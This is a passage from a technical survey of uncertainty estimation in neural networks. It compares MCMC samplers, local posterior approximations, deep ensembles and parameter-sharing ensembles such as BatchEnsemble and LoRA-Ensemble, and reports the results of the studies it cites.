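The original Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the whole training set at every step. It draws a random velocity, simulates frictionless motion for many small steps, and accepts or rejects the endpoint. An exact simulation would keep the total energy constant, so the acceptance test uses the change in energy to correct for numerical error. HMC therefore avoids the bias of the mini-batch methods, but it requires an enormous amount of computation.

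### Why a chain stays near its start

To move between two valleys, a chain with small steps has to cross the higher ground between them. If the lowest route across rises B nats above the valley floor, the posterior density at the top of that route is e^(−B) times the density at the floor. The chain therefore seldom goes there, and the typical waiting time for a crossing grows roughly as e^B.

Since U is a sum over the training set, a small rise in the average loss is a large barrier. For 50,000 training examples:

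| Rise in loss per example | Barrier B | Factor e^B in the waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 nats | 5 nats | 148 |
| 0.001 nats | 50 nats | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.1 nats | 5,000 nats | about 10²¹⁷¹ |

A chain taking small steps will never cross the barrier of 5,000 nats. Momentum helps little, because the average kinetic energy in any one direction is only half a nat. Many practitioners also sample from a "cold" posterior proportional to exp(−U/T), with a temperature T below 1, which raises the barrier. At T = 0.1, it rises from 5,000 nats to 50,000.

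This argument depends on the path along which the barrier is measured. Low-loss curves often connect independently trained networks, so the straight-line barrier is only an upper limit on the barrier the chain must cross. Some barriers also separate networks that compute the same function with their units in a different order. But a low-loss path may be so narrow that a chain moving at random through millions of dimensions takes a very long time to find it. The calculation therefore can't determine how much of the posterior a real chain explores, and researchers have to measure it.

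### Samples around one solution

The best-known measurement is the 2019 comparison by Fort and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10, saved checkpoints along each run, and repeated the runs from different random starts. They also sampled weights around finished solutions by moving in random directions, randomly switching off neurons (dropout), and fitting Gaussians to the weights near the end of training. The main comparison did not include a posterior sampling chain, but these sampling methods are a reasonable stand-in for a short one because they all stay near one solution.

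Checkpoints from one run became more similar in their weights as training went on, and late ones seldom disagreed about a label. Separate runs differed in both weights and predictions, even when they were equally accurate. In a two-dimensional map of the predictions, each run formed its own cluster. At a given accuracy, none of the methods tested for sampling around a finished solution produced predictions as diverse as those from independent starts.

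Under distribution shift, ensembling independent networks again helped more than sampling around one of them. The tests used artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Combining the two methods helped further, although the local samples contributed less as the number of independent networks grew. Independent networks also disagreed more than the local samples did about photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of the training classes.

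Gillis and Trappenberg still attribute the success of deep ensembles to this difference between one mode and several. The comparison supports this explanation for samples that stay close to a finished solution, but it doesn't show what a much longer chain would find.

### Approximations with a single peak

Some methods cover only one mode because of how they represent the posterior. The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network θ* and approximates U near it by a quadratic bowl:

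U(θ) ≈ U(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of U at θ*. The corresponding posterior is a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. Its samples all lie near θ*, however many other modes the true posterior has.

Variational inference fits a simple distribution q to the posterior p by minimizing the KL divergence from q to p. Usually q is a Gaussian, often with independent weights ("mean-field"). The KL divergence heavily penalizes q for putting probability where p has almost none, such as between two modes. If p has two equal Gaussian peaks at −5 and 5, each with variance 1, then a q that matches one peak exactly has a divergence of about ln 2, or 0.69. A wide Gaussian with the same mean and variance as p has a divergence of about 3.7. Minimizing the divergence therefore favors a q that covers one peak and misses the other, which holds half of the probability.

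Drawing more samples from a single-Gaussian approximation can't restore the missing mode. Variational methods can avoid the problem by using a richer q, and Stein methods do so by moving a group of networks that repel one another. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* notes that the restriction to one Gaussian is mainly a convenience. The same page gives the usual number of weight settings as about 10 to 100, so a method loses a lot by drawing them all from around one peak.

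### Restarting the step size

Zhang and colleagues tried to get several modes out of a single chain by making the step size large again at regular intervals. If r is the fraction of the current cycle that is complete, the step size is

α = (α₀/2) × [cos(πr) + 1]

The step size falls from α₀ to zero over each cycle, then jumps back to α₀ when the next one begins. For most of the cycle, the algorithm runs gradient descent without added noise, at first with steps large enough to leave the old basin. Near the end, when the steps are small, it switches to SGLD or SGHMC and saves samples. The CIFAR-10 experiment used four cycles of 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The algorithm saved three samples per cycle during the last 10 epochs, when the step size was below a tenth of α₀.

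The exponential waiting time does not apply early in a cycle, because large steps can carry the weights past a barrier without following the landscape closely. But those steps do not sample from the posterior, so the chain is not guaranteed to land in each basin as often as the basin's posterior probability warrants. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for weighting the cycles, but suggest equal weights in practice because they found that the samples had similarly high likelihoods.

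They first tested the schedule on a two-dimensional distribution with 25 peaks. Together, four ordinary SGLD chains of 50,000 steps each found only four of the peaks, while four cyclical chains of the same length found all 25.

With an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, the 12 cyclical samples formed four clusters in weight space, while the samples from an ordinary chain formed one. Test error rose sharply along the straight line between samples from neighbouring cycles but stayed smooth between samples from the ordinary chain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cycles reached different modes. The rise in error is weaker evidence for this than the ensembles' test errors, because a curved path of low error might still connect the samples.

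| Method | Epochs in total | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, gradient descent with momentum | 200 | 5.17% | 22.98% |
| Ordinary SGLD, one chain | 200 | 5.20% | 23.23% |
| Cyclical SGLD, one chain | 200 | 4.29% | 20.55% |
| Ordinary SGLD, four chains | 800 | 4.15% | 20.29% |
| Cyclical SGLD, four chains | 800 | 4.09% | 19.37% |

Averaging 20 samples from one ordinary SGLD chain was no better than using a single network trained with momentum. Restarting the step size recovered most of the benefit of four separate chains with a quarter of the computation. The restarts seem to matter more than the sampling, because saving just one optimized network at the end of each cycle reduced the errors to 4.39% and 20.81%.

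Cyclical sampling also improved uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it on images of letters, where an ideal classifier would be maximally uncertain. Cyclical samplers produced fewer confident predictions than ordinary samplers. However, Fort and colleagues found that cyclical sampling produced less diverse predictions than independent training runs, so it does not fully replace separate training.

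### What a very long chain finds

All of these methods use approximations to save computation, so a failure could come from the approximation or from the posterior itself. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tried to separate these causes by running full-batch HMC on 512 specialized processors. Their main image classifier was a 20-layer residual network trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step needed the gradient over all the training images. They ran three chains and kept 240 samples from each. The experiment took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

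The researchers used a statistic called R̂ to check whether the chains had explored the same posterior. R̂ compares the variance of the pooled samples with the average variance within each chain. It is close to 1 when every chain covers the same range, because pooling then adds no variance, and larger when each chain is stuck in its own region.

R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted class probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test set and 98% of those on a set of film reviews. Most of the weights also had small R̂ values, but some had very large ones, so the chains had clearly not covered the same weight values. With total computing fixed, two or three chains gave only slightly better results than one.

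The chains stay confined in weight space, but the functions they sample show little collapse. Izmailov and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a chain jumped between isolated modes. They infer that the posterior contains connected regions with a wide variety of functions, and that HMC can move through them efficiently. When they plotted the posterior on a plane through three samples from one chain, the samples appeared to lie in three separate modes. The chain had moved between them, so a route must have existed outside the plane. For some test images, samples from one chain alternated between giving the true label a probability near 1 and a probability near 0.

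One chain predicted the same label as the other two combined for 94% of images in the ordinary test set and 86% of corrupted images. Some of that gap may come from the limited number of samples, but a single chain probably represents the posterior less completely on inputs unlike the training data.

*How Good is a Single Basin?* supports the idea that a basin can hold many useful functions. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) built ensembles whose members were confined to one basin, and found that tighter connections between members made the ensembles worse. They then used distillation to train members within one basin to imitate networks from other basins, which narrowed the gap with deep ensembles. The basin evidently contained functions much like those of a deep ensemble, but ordinary training within it had not found them.

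### Does a more faithful posterior give better uncertainty?

Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC with methods that need less compute, on clean and corrupted images. The corrupted set includes 16 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. "Agreement" is the share of clean test images on which a method predicts the same label as HMC.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy, corrupted |
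|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% (between chains) | 70.9% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| One network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |

On clean images, HMC had the best accuracy and likelihood. The single network had the worst ECE, and the other methods, including HMC, had similar ECEs. On CIFAR-10, HMC tended to be underconfident, and deep ensembles and variational inference had the best-calibrated predictions.

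For OOD detection, the researchers used the confidence of the averaged prediction. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, HMC had an AUROC of 0.857 and the deep ensemble had 0.853. With images of house numbers, HMC had 0.881 and the ensemble had 0.853. These gains are modest for the amount of computing. A specialized method based on distances between features reached 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on house numbers.

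The ranking reversed on corrupted images, where HMC was the least accurate method in the table and did worse than even a single network at high corruption intensities. Sampling from a colder posterior, which concentrates more on the best-fitting weights, improved the results considerably. One plausible reason for HMC's poor accuracy is that the training images leave some directions in weight space almost unconstrained, so an accurate sampler keeps the prior's random values in those directions. These values hardly affect predictions on clean images, but noise or blur can make them matter.

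The result limits what we can conclude from mode collapse alone, because an ensemble can represent the posterior more faithfully than its competitors, have members that disagree a good deal, and still make worse predictions on damaged inputs. The HMC study also used no data augmentation (the random cropping and flipping that most image classifiers rely on), so its accuracies are lower than usual and its posterior differs from the one practitioners normally work with.

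### Adding local samples to a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble has only one network in each mode it finds, so sampling around each network should add information about the rest of the mode. Wilson and Izmailov reported gains from this approach with MultiSWAG. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen et al., 2025) tested it with more methods and larger ensembles, and found that the benefit disappeared as the ensembles grew.

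They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, film reviews and molecular properties. Then they added a local distribution around each network in one of three ways:

- SWAG continues training with a constant learning rate and fits a Gaussian to the weights it passes through.
- The last-layer Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian on the final layer only and leaves the rest of the network fixed.
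- A refined version uses a learned transformation, called a normalizing flow, to reshape the last-layer Gaussian.

The comparison also included SWA, which averages the weights from the SWAG run into one network and does no sampling. For every ensemble size, the five methods were ranked from 1 (best) to 5 by the average log probability of the true answer, which is the NLL with its sign reversed. The table shows the mean ranks.

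| Method | 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep ensemble | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Laplace with a flow | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Local samples help a single network a great deal. At five members, which Gillis and Trappenberg describe as common in practice, SWAG still ranked slightly better than the plain ensemble. At 10 and 20 members, the plain ensemble ranked first, and it also had the best ranks for calibration.

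Jordahn and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Performance levelled off at about 200 samples, so a shortage of samples was not the cause. Weighting the ensemble members by their validation performance made no difference, because the best weights were almost equal. Shrinking the Gaussians helped in all but one of the cases they tried on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width beat both the full Gaussian and the plain ensemble. The local distributions were therefore too wide for a large ensemble, even though they suited the individual networks.

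This probably has to do with tuning, since the researchers chose the settings that gave each network the best uncertainty estimates on its own. Suppose every member has a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. If the members' mistakes partly cancel, the averaged prediction will be right more than 80% of the time, but its confidence cannot exceed 0.8, so the ensemble will be underconfident. Jordahn and colleagues suggest tuning the members jointly. They also note that all three local methods are crude approximations, so the result does not show that sampling from the true posterior around each mode would be harmful.

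The ensembles with local samples kept a small AUROC advantage on OOD detection, even at 10 and 20 members. A uniform loss of confidence would not change AUROC, so the local samples must have changed uncertainty differently on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In large ensembles, the gain came with worse predictions on familiar data, and the best local method varied with the dataset and the network. A few networks with last-layer samples may still be preferable when memory is limited. Adding SWAG is harder to justify because its covariance can take many times as much memory as the network.

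### Chains that start from separate networks

Recent samplers avoid the barrier problem by starting a separate chain from each member of a deep ensemble. Separate training finds the modes, and each chain explores only the area around its own. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, combined this approach with a sampler that moves at constant speed:

dθ = u dt

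du = (I − uuᵀ) [∇ln p(θ | D) dt / (d − 1) + η dW]

Here u is a unit vector in the direction of travel, d is the number of weights, and η dW is random noise. The factor I − uuᵀ removes any push along u, so the gradient and the noise can change the sampler's direction but not its speed. The method skips HMC's accept-or-reject test and controls the error through its step size instead. Each chain runs for 50,000 steps of warmup and tuning, then another 10,000 to collect samples. On small regression problems, sampling usually took about as long as training the deep ensemble.

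The image experiments directly compare sampling around one solution with training several. The table gives the NLL of the averaged prediction on small greyscale images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

| Task and number of weights | One network | One chain | Deep ensemble | A chain from every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7,452 | 0.299 | 0.209 | 0.179 | 0.129 |
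| Clothing, 7,452 | 0.725 | 0.684 | 0.486 | 0.430 |
| Clothing, 61,706 | 0.361 | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.216 |

A deep ensemble did better than one chain with the smaller network, by a wide margin on clothing images. With the larger network, one chain did as well as the deep ensemble, and adding chains helped only a little. The larger network's result fits the HMC finding that a connected region can contain many different functions, although two architectures are too few to establish a trend. Unlike in the study of local Gaussians, sampling around each member improved the ensemble in all three cases.

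These networks are tiny by current standards, and the sampler needs the whole training set at every step. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapted the sampler to mini-batches. They found that mini-batch noise can replace the random term, but only if it is equally strong in every direction. In real networks the noise is uneven, which biases the samples, so they rescale the weights to even it out. Large networks also made the simulation unstable, so the final version adjusts its step size automatically and rejects any step with an unusually large energy error.

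Ensembles of chains were tested on CIFAR-10 using an 18-layer residual network with 11.2 million weights. The negative log-likelihood of the averaged prediction was 0.303 for a deep ensemble, 0.260 for the new sampler and 0.258 for cyclical SGLD. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using a vision transformer with 22 million weights, the values were 0.986, 0.771 and 0.782, in the same order. Accuracy changed much less, from 76.9% for the deep ensemble to 77.3% for the new sampler, so the improvement was mostly in the predicted probabilities. The AUROC scores in this comparison measure how well the classifiers separate the known classes, not how they handle out-of-distribution inputs.

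The new sampler can also cross at least low barriers. A single chain moved between the peaks of a test distribution with 25 modes. Neighbouring peaks are 2 units apart and have a variance of 0.3 in each direction, so the barrier between them is only about 1 nat, compared with the 5,000 nats that can separate two networks along a straight line. The image experiments still relied on separate starts.

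*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) also reports that sampling gives better predictions and uncertainty estimates than approximate Bayesian methods, in benchmarks that include a small residual network on CIFAR-10. In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that sampling now takes no more computation than methods based on optimization. They say two core problems remain, which are exploring the posterior sufficiently and distilling many samples into something fast enough to use. Without distillation, an ensemble of a thousand networks has to run all of them for every prediction.

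## Image classifiers that share a checkpoint or a backbone

Most of the networks in the previous section started from random weights. With larger image models, practitioners usually start from a checkpoint, the saved weights of a network already trained on a large collection of images. They replace its output layer and fine-tune it on their own task. Pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning, so the obvious way to get five networks with little compute is to fine-tune one checkpoint five times. An ensemble needs even less compute if its members share one network, the backbone, and each has only a small set of weights of its own. In both cases, the members lose the separate random starts that make deep ensembles diverse.

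### Why fine-tuned copies stay in one basin

If two copies of a checkpoint θ₀ are fine-tuned to θ₀ + d₁ and θ₀ + d₂, the distance between them is at most ‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖, so copies that each move only a little stay close together. Practitioners choose small learning rates because large steps damage the pretrained features, and they often stop after a few epochs because those features already suit the new task. The copies see the training images in different random orders, but only the new output layer starts from different random weights. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, an output layer for 100 classes holds about 205,000 of the 23.7 million weights, or less than 1%.

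Starting from the same weights also keeps the neurons in the same order, so permutation symmetry does not create a barrier between copies as it can between networks trained from scratch. This shared order may partly explain the absence of a barrier, so the copies' predictions must be compared to tell whether sharing a basin makes the ensemble worse.

In 2020, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang reported that networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually lie in the same basin. The same year, Mustafa and colleagues found that ensembles of such networks are less diverse and less accurate than ensembles built from different checkpoints. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) examined both effects together and named the shared region the pre-train basin.

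### One checkpoint or five

The main experiments used two sets of five ResNet-50 checkpoints, each checkpoint pretrained separately on ImageNet. One set came from supervised pretraining, which uses the image labels, and the other from self-supervised pretraining, which does not. The target tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN-397, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. Every ensemble had five members, fine-tuned either from one checkpoint or from five different ones. The two kinds of ensemble used the same architecture, data and fine-tuning settings. The table gives their accuracies.

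| Pretraining and task | One checkpoint | Five checkpoints | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.69% | 0.17 |
| Supervised, CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.82% | 1.17 |
| Supervised, SUN-397 | 62.23% | 64.65% | 2.42 |
| Self-supervised, CIFAR-10 | 97.97% | 98.14% | 0.17 |
| Self-supervised, CIFAR-100 | 87.33% | 88.10% | 0.77 |
| Self-supervised, SUN-397 | 65.77% | 67.04% | 1.27 |

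With supervised pretraining, a single fine-tuned network averaged 84.47% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Ensembling added 2.35 points when the networks came from five checkpoints, but only 1.18 points, about half as much, when they all came from one. Individual networks were equally accurate in both ensembles, but two networks from the same checkpoint disagreed on roughly 9% of test images, compared with 13% for networks from different checkpoints.

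Short training cannot fully explain the lost diversity. The best schedule for SUN-397 with supervised pretraining was 256 epochs at a very low learning rate, and sharing a checkpoint reduced accuracy the most in this case.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues checked whether the copies shared a basin by measuring accuracy along the straight line between the weights of random pairs from the same ensemble. They found no significant drop on training or test images.

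### Pushing members out of the basin

If the basin limits diversity, larger steps might help by carrying members out of it. The researchers tried this with snapshot ensembles, a method from 2017 that resembles the cyclical samplers but adds no Langevin noise. Their version fine-tunes the first network as usual, then raises and lowers the learning rate again and saves a second network at the end of the cycle. The next cycle continues from that network.

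They also proposed a variant called StarSSE. It fine-tunes one network in the ordinary way, then trains each of the other members separately, starting from that network. Later members therefore do not drift further and further from the checkpoint.

The table shows results for CIFAR-100 with self-supervised pretraining. Disagreement is the rate at which two members predict different labels, divided by the higher of their error rates and multiplied by 100.

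| Ensemble of five | Average accuracy of members | Disagreement | Accuracy of ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from one checkpoint | 85.96% | 66 | 87.33% |
| Fine-tuned from five checkpoints | 85.96% | 80 | 88.10% |
| Snapshots, low learning rate | 85.87% | 47 | 86.57% |
| Snapshots, best setting | 85.27% | 72 | 87.11% |
| Snapshots, high learning rate and long cycles | 82.52% | 81 | 85.60% |
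| StarSSE, best setting | 85.79% | 72 | 87.63% |
| StarSSE, high learning rate and long cycles | 83.65% | 82 | 86.20% |

With a high learning rate and long cycles, the snapshots did leave the basin, and accuracy dropped along the line between the weights of the first and last snapshots. The snapshots disagreed as much as networks from five checkpoints, yet their ensemble was less accurate than an average single network after ordinary fine-tuning. Training accuracy stayed at its maximum or rose from cycle to cycle, while test accuracy fell. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that the networks overfitted the small target dataset and lost the advantages of pretraining. In support of this, a penalty on moving away from the first fine-tuned network raised the ensemble's accuracy from 85.60% to 87.26%.

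The other four checkpoints lead to good networks outside the basin, but training on the target task alone does not reach them. The researchers leave open whether a method that also accounted for the pretraining task could do so.

StarSSE worked best when it stayed inside the basin. With supervised pretraining, it reached 86.30% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 64.20% on SUN-397, closing 56% and 81% of the accuracy gap between fine-tuning from one checkpoint and from five. With self-supervised pretraining, it closed 39% and 47% of the gap. On CIFAR-10 with supervised pretraining, however, it scored 97.39%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning from one checkpoint.

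The comparison probably favors StarSSE slightly, because it used the settings that gave the best ensemble of five, while ordinary fine-tuning used those that gave the best individual networks. StarSSE's averages also come from only two runs.

Two other ways of using a single checkpoint were still less accurate than the five-checkpoint ensemble. Varying the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs between members raised the one-checkpoint ensemble from 87.33% to 87.60% on CIFAR-100, but it also raised the five-checkpoint ensemble from 88.10% to 88.25%. Sampling members from a Gaussian around one fine-tuned network was less accurate than fine-tuning each member separately. A Laplace approximation gave 86.01%, almost the same as a single network, and SWAG gave 86.99%.

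### Corrupted images and calibration

These figures are all accuracies on clean images. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the best snapshot and StarSSE ensembles were less accurate than ordinary ensembles from one checkpoint, because each member was less accurate, even though the members still disagreed more. With self-supervised pretraining, StarSSE members averaged 57.9% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 58.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Snapshots taken at a low learning rate were so alike that adding more of them hardly changed the accuracy.

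When ensemble members share a basin, averaging their weights into a single network can be worthwhile. On corrupted images, the average of the StarSSE networks did better than both the StarSSE ensemble and the ordinary one-checkpoint ensemble. The averaged network needs only one forward pass, but it cannot estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between members.

Other studies measured calibration. Suteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, fine-tuned four copies of one pretrained vision transformer. The ensemble had a lower ECE than a single network, at 2.9% versus 4.2% on CIFAR-100 and 1.3% versus 4.1% on ImageNet. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that ensembles of three classifiers were better calibrated under distribution shift than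 their individual members, including when the classifiers were fine-tuned foundation models. The three were drawn at random from a pool of trained models, so the result does not isolate the effect of a shared checkpoint. Copies of one checkpoint can evidently still improve calibration, but neither study tests how much more five checkpoints would improve it.

Using different pretrained models does not guarantee diversity. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) compared six models with different architectures on brain scans. Any two models gave the same answer for at least 95.4% of the test images. All six were wrong on 52 of about 1,600 images, and those 52 account for roughly 70% of their majority vote's mistakes. Ambiguous or mislabelled scans could produce this pattern regardless of how the models were trained. Averaging the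 six models' predictions still gave the lowest expected calibration error of all the methods compared, 0.019.

### BatchEnsemble

Suppose that a layer has a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns. BatchEnsemble gives member i two short vectors, rᵢ with m entries and sᵢ with n entries, and uses

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. The weight in row a and column b is multiplied by entry a of rᵢ and entry b of sᵢ. The matrix rᵢsᵢᵀ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one another. For a 512 × 512 layer and four members, separate networks need 1,048,576 weights and BatchEnsemble needs 266,240.

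The saving restricts how members can differ. With r = (2, 1) and s = (1, 3), the multipliers for a 2 × 2 matrix are 2 and 6 in the top row and 1 and 3 in the bottom row. The products along the two diagonals are equal (2 × 3 = 6 × 1), as they are for any r and s. No member can double one weight and leave the other three unchanged, because 2 × 1 does not equal 1 × 1. Zamyatin and colleagues prove more generally that the combinations of weights BatchEnsemble can reach have measure zero among those that separate networks can reach. This alone does not show that the members must behave alike, since every method that shares most of the weights has a similar restriction.

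Zamyatin and colleagues trained ensembles of four 18-layer residual networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, using five random seeds. They tested the ensembles on clean images, images corrupted at the strongest level, and photographs of house numbers as out-of-distribution data. For comparison, they included four predictions from one network with dropout left on.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers | Mutual information, house numbers |
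|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 | 0.893 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.888 | 0.010 |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.884 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.924 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble was close to a single network on every measure. Its mutual information on house numbers was about a twenty-eighth of the deep ensemble's, so the members hardly disagreed even about images that belonged to none of their classes. The near-identical members trained on handwritten digits also kept predicting the same labels as each other for corrupted digits and pictures of clothing.

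Dropout had twelve times the mutual information of BatchEnsemble on house numbers but a similar AUROC, so more disagreement does not automatically improve detection. However, the AUROC here is computed from the confidence of the averaged prediction, not from the disagreement.

Suteu and Şerban point out that members of such an ensemble all minimize the same loss on the same data, so nothing in the training objective makes them differ. The members' vectors start from different random values, but this evidently had little effect on the predictions. When Zamyatin and colleagues gave each convolution more multipliers of its own, mutual information on house numbers rose to 0.043 and AUROC to 0.911, while accuracy on clean images fell to 93.1%.

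The original BatchEnsemble paper, by Wen and colleagues in 2020, reported better results. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to Wen and colleagues' larger networks and longer training, which lasted at least 250 epochs instead of 75. Larger networks alone do not seem to be enough, though. In benchmark results that Suteu and Şerban reproduce, BatchEnsemble with a much larger residual network on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 2.7%, compared with 2.9% for a single network. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 78.3% for a single network.

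### LoRA-Ensemble

LoRA-Ensemble adds to the shared weights instead of rescaling them. Member i uses

Wᵢ = W₀ + BᵢAᵢ

where W₀ is a frozen pretrained matrix, Bᵢ has r columns and Aᵢ has r rows. The rank r is small, often 4 or 8. For a 768 × 768 matrix and r = 8, each member trains 12,288 weights instead of 589,824. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues applied this to the attention layers of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives their results with 16 members on CIFAR-100 and on HAM10000, a collection of photographs of skin lesions.

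| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE | NLL | Accuracy, skin lesions | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all weights fine-tuned | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.181 | 84.1% | 0.139 | 1.138 |
| One network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.671 | 83.2% | 0.085 | 0.569 |
| 16 networks, all weights fine-tuned | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.745 | 85.8% | 0.105 | 0.536 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.587 | 88.0% | 0.037 | 0.342 |

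LoRA-Ensemble beat the ensemble of 16 separately fine-tuned networks on every measure. But a single network with LoRA, which has no diversity, already had a lower ECE than those 16 networks on both tasks, so much of the improvement in calibration must come from training fewer weights. On CIFAR-100, combining 16 LoRA members raised ECE from 0.014 to 0.035 because the members were already underconfident and averaging their predictions increased the underconfidence.

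Ensembling still improved NLL on both tasks, and it cut ECE by more than half on skin lesions. Extra weights do not explain these gains, since a single network with about as many trainable LoRA weights as the whole ensemble reached only 77.0% on CIFAR-100.

The researchers also found that LoRA members disagreed more about skin lesions than the fully fine-tuned networks did. The LoRA members' weight changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions, whereas the fully fine-tuned networks stayed close to the checkpoint. Predictions depend on how far each member moves and in which directions, so LoRA members can disagree more even though they have far fewer weights to vary. Each LoRA member starts with its own random matrices, while the fully fine-tuned networks all start from the same values except in the output layer.

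With two smaller transformers, however, full fine-tuning gave more accurate ensembles than LoRA-Ensemble on skin lesions (90.4% against 88.9%, and 91.5% against 90.4%), although LoRA-Ensemble still had the lower ECE. The skin-lesion accuracies may be somewhat too high for every method, because the researchers split the data by image and did not keep photographs of the same lesion or patient together.

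### Singular value ensembles

Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, restricted the members even further. Any weight matrix can be written as

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the layer's input, and the columns of U are directions in its output. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which set how strongly each input direction contributes to the matching output direction. All members share the pretrained U and V, but each has its own singular values, biases and output layer. Each member can therefore strengthen or weaken the pretrained directions but cannot learn new ones. For a square matrix, this method uses fewer trainable multipliers than BatchEnsemble.

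Before training, the method multiplies every singular value by a random factor close to 1. The researchers varied the size of these changes using four ensemble members on Flowers102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower.

| Typical initial change | Accuracy | ECE | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 1.98% | 0 |
| 1% | 94.8% | 0.68% | 0.039 |
| 10% | 76.3% | 2.66% | 0.106 |

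Without any initial change, the members stayed identical throughout training. A 1% change was enough to make them usefully different, and accuracy rose by four points. A 10% change produced the most disagreement and by far the worst classifier. Comparing these rows gives better evidence for the value of diversity than comparing fine-tuning methods, because the number and kind of trainable weights are the same in every row.

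On CIFAR-100, the singular value ensemble had an accuracy of 85.6% and an ECE of 2.1%, compared with 85.4% and 3.9% for four fully fine-tuned networks. LoRA-Ensemble did better than both, with 88.2% and 1.1%. As with LoRA, much of the calibration is already present in a single network. One network with trainable singular values had an ECE of 1.1%, lower than the singular value ensemble's. On a dataset of textures, the singular value ensemble reached 79.5% accuracy after ten epochs, compared with 78.4% for one network with trainable singular values and 65.4% for an ensemble of four fully fine-tuned networks. The fully fine-tuned networks had probably not adapted well in so short a time, so the singular value ensemble's lead over them is weak evidence of diversity.

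Mutual information measures the members' disagreement more directly. The averages below are from a single run with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data.

| Ensemble of four | Mutual information, familiar | Mutual information, unfamiliar | AUROC from mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned networks | 0.110 | 0.354 | 82.5% |
| Singular value ensemble | 0.007 | 0.026 | 82.7% |

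Members of the singular value ensemble disagreed less than a tenth as much on both datasets, but the ensemble ranked unfamiliar images above familiar ones equally well. AUROC does not reflect the difference in scale, so anyone replacing one kind of ensemble with the other would still have to choose a new alarm threshold.

### Whether the results conflict

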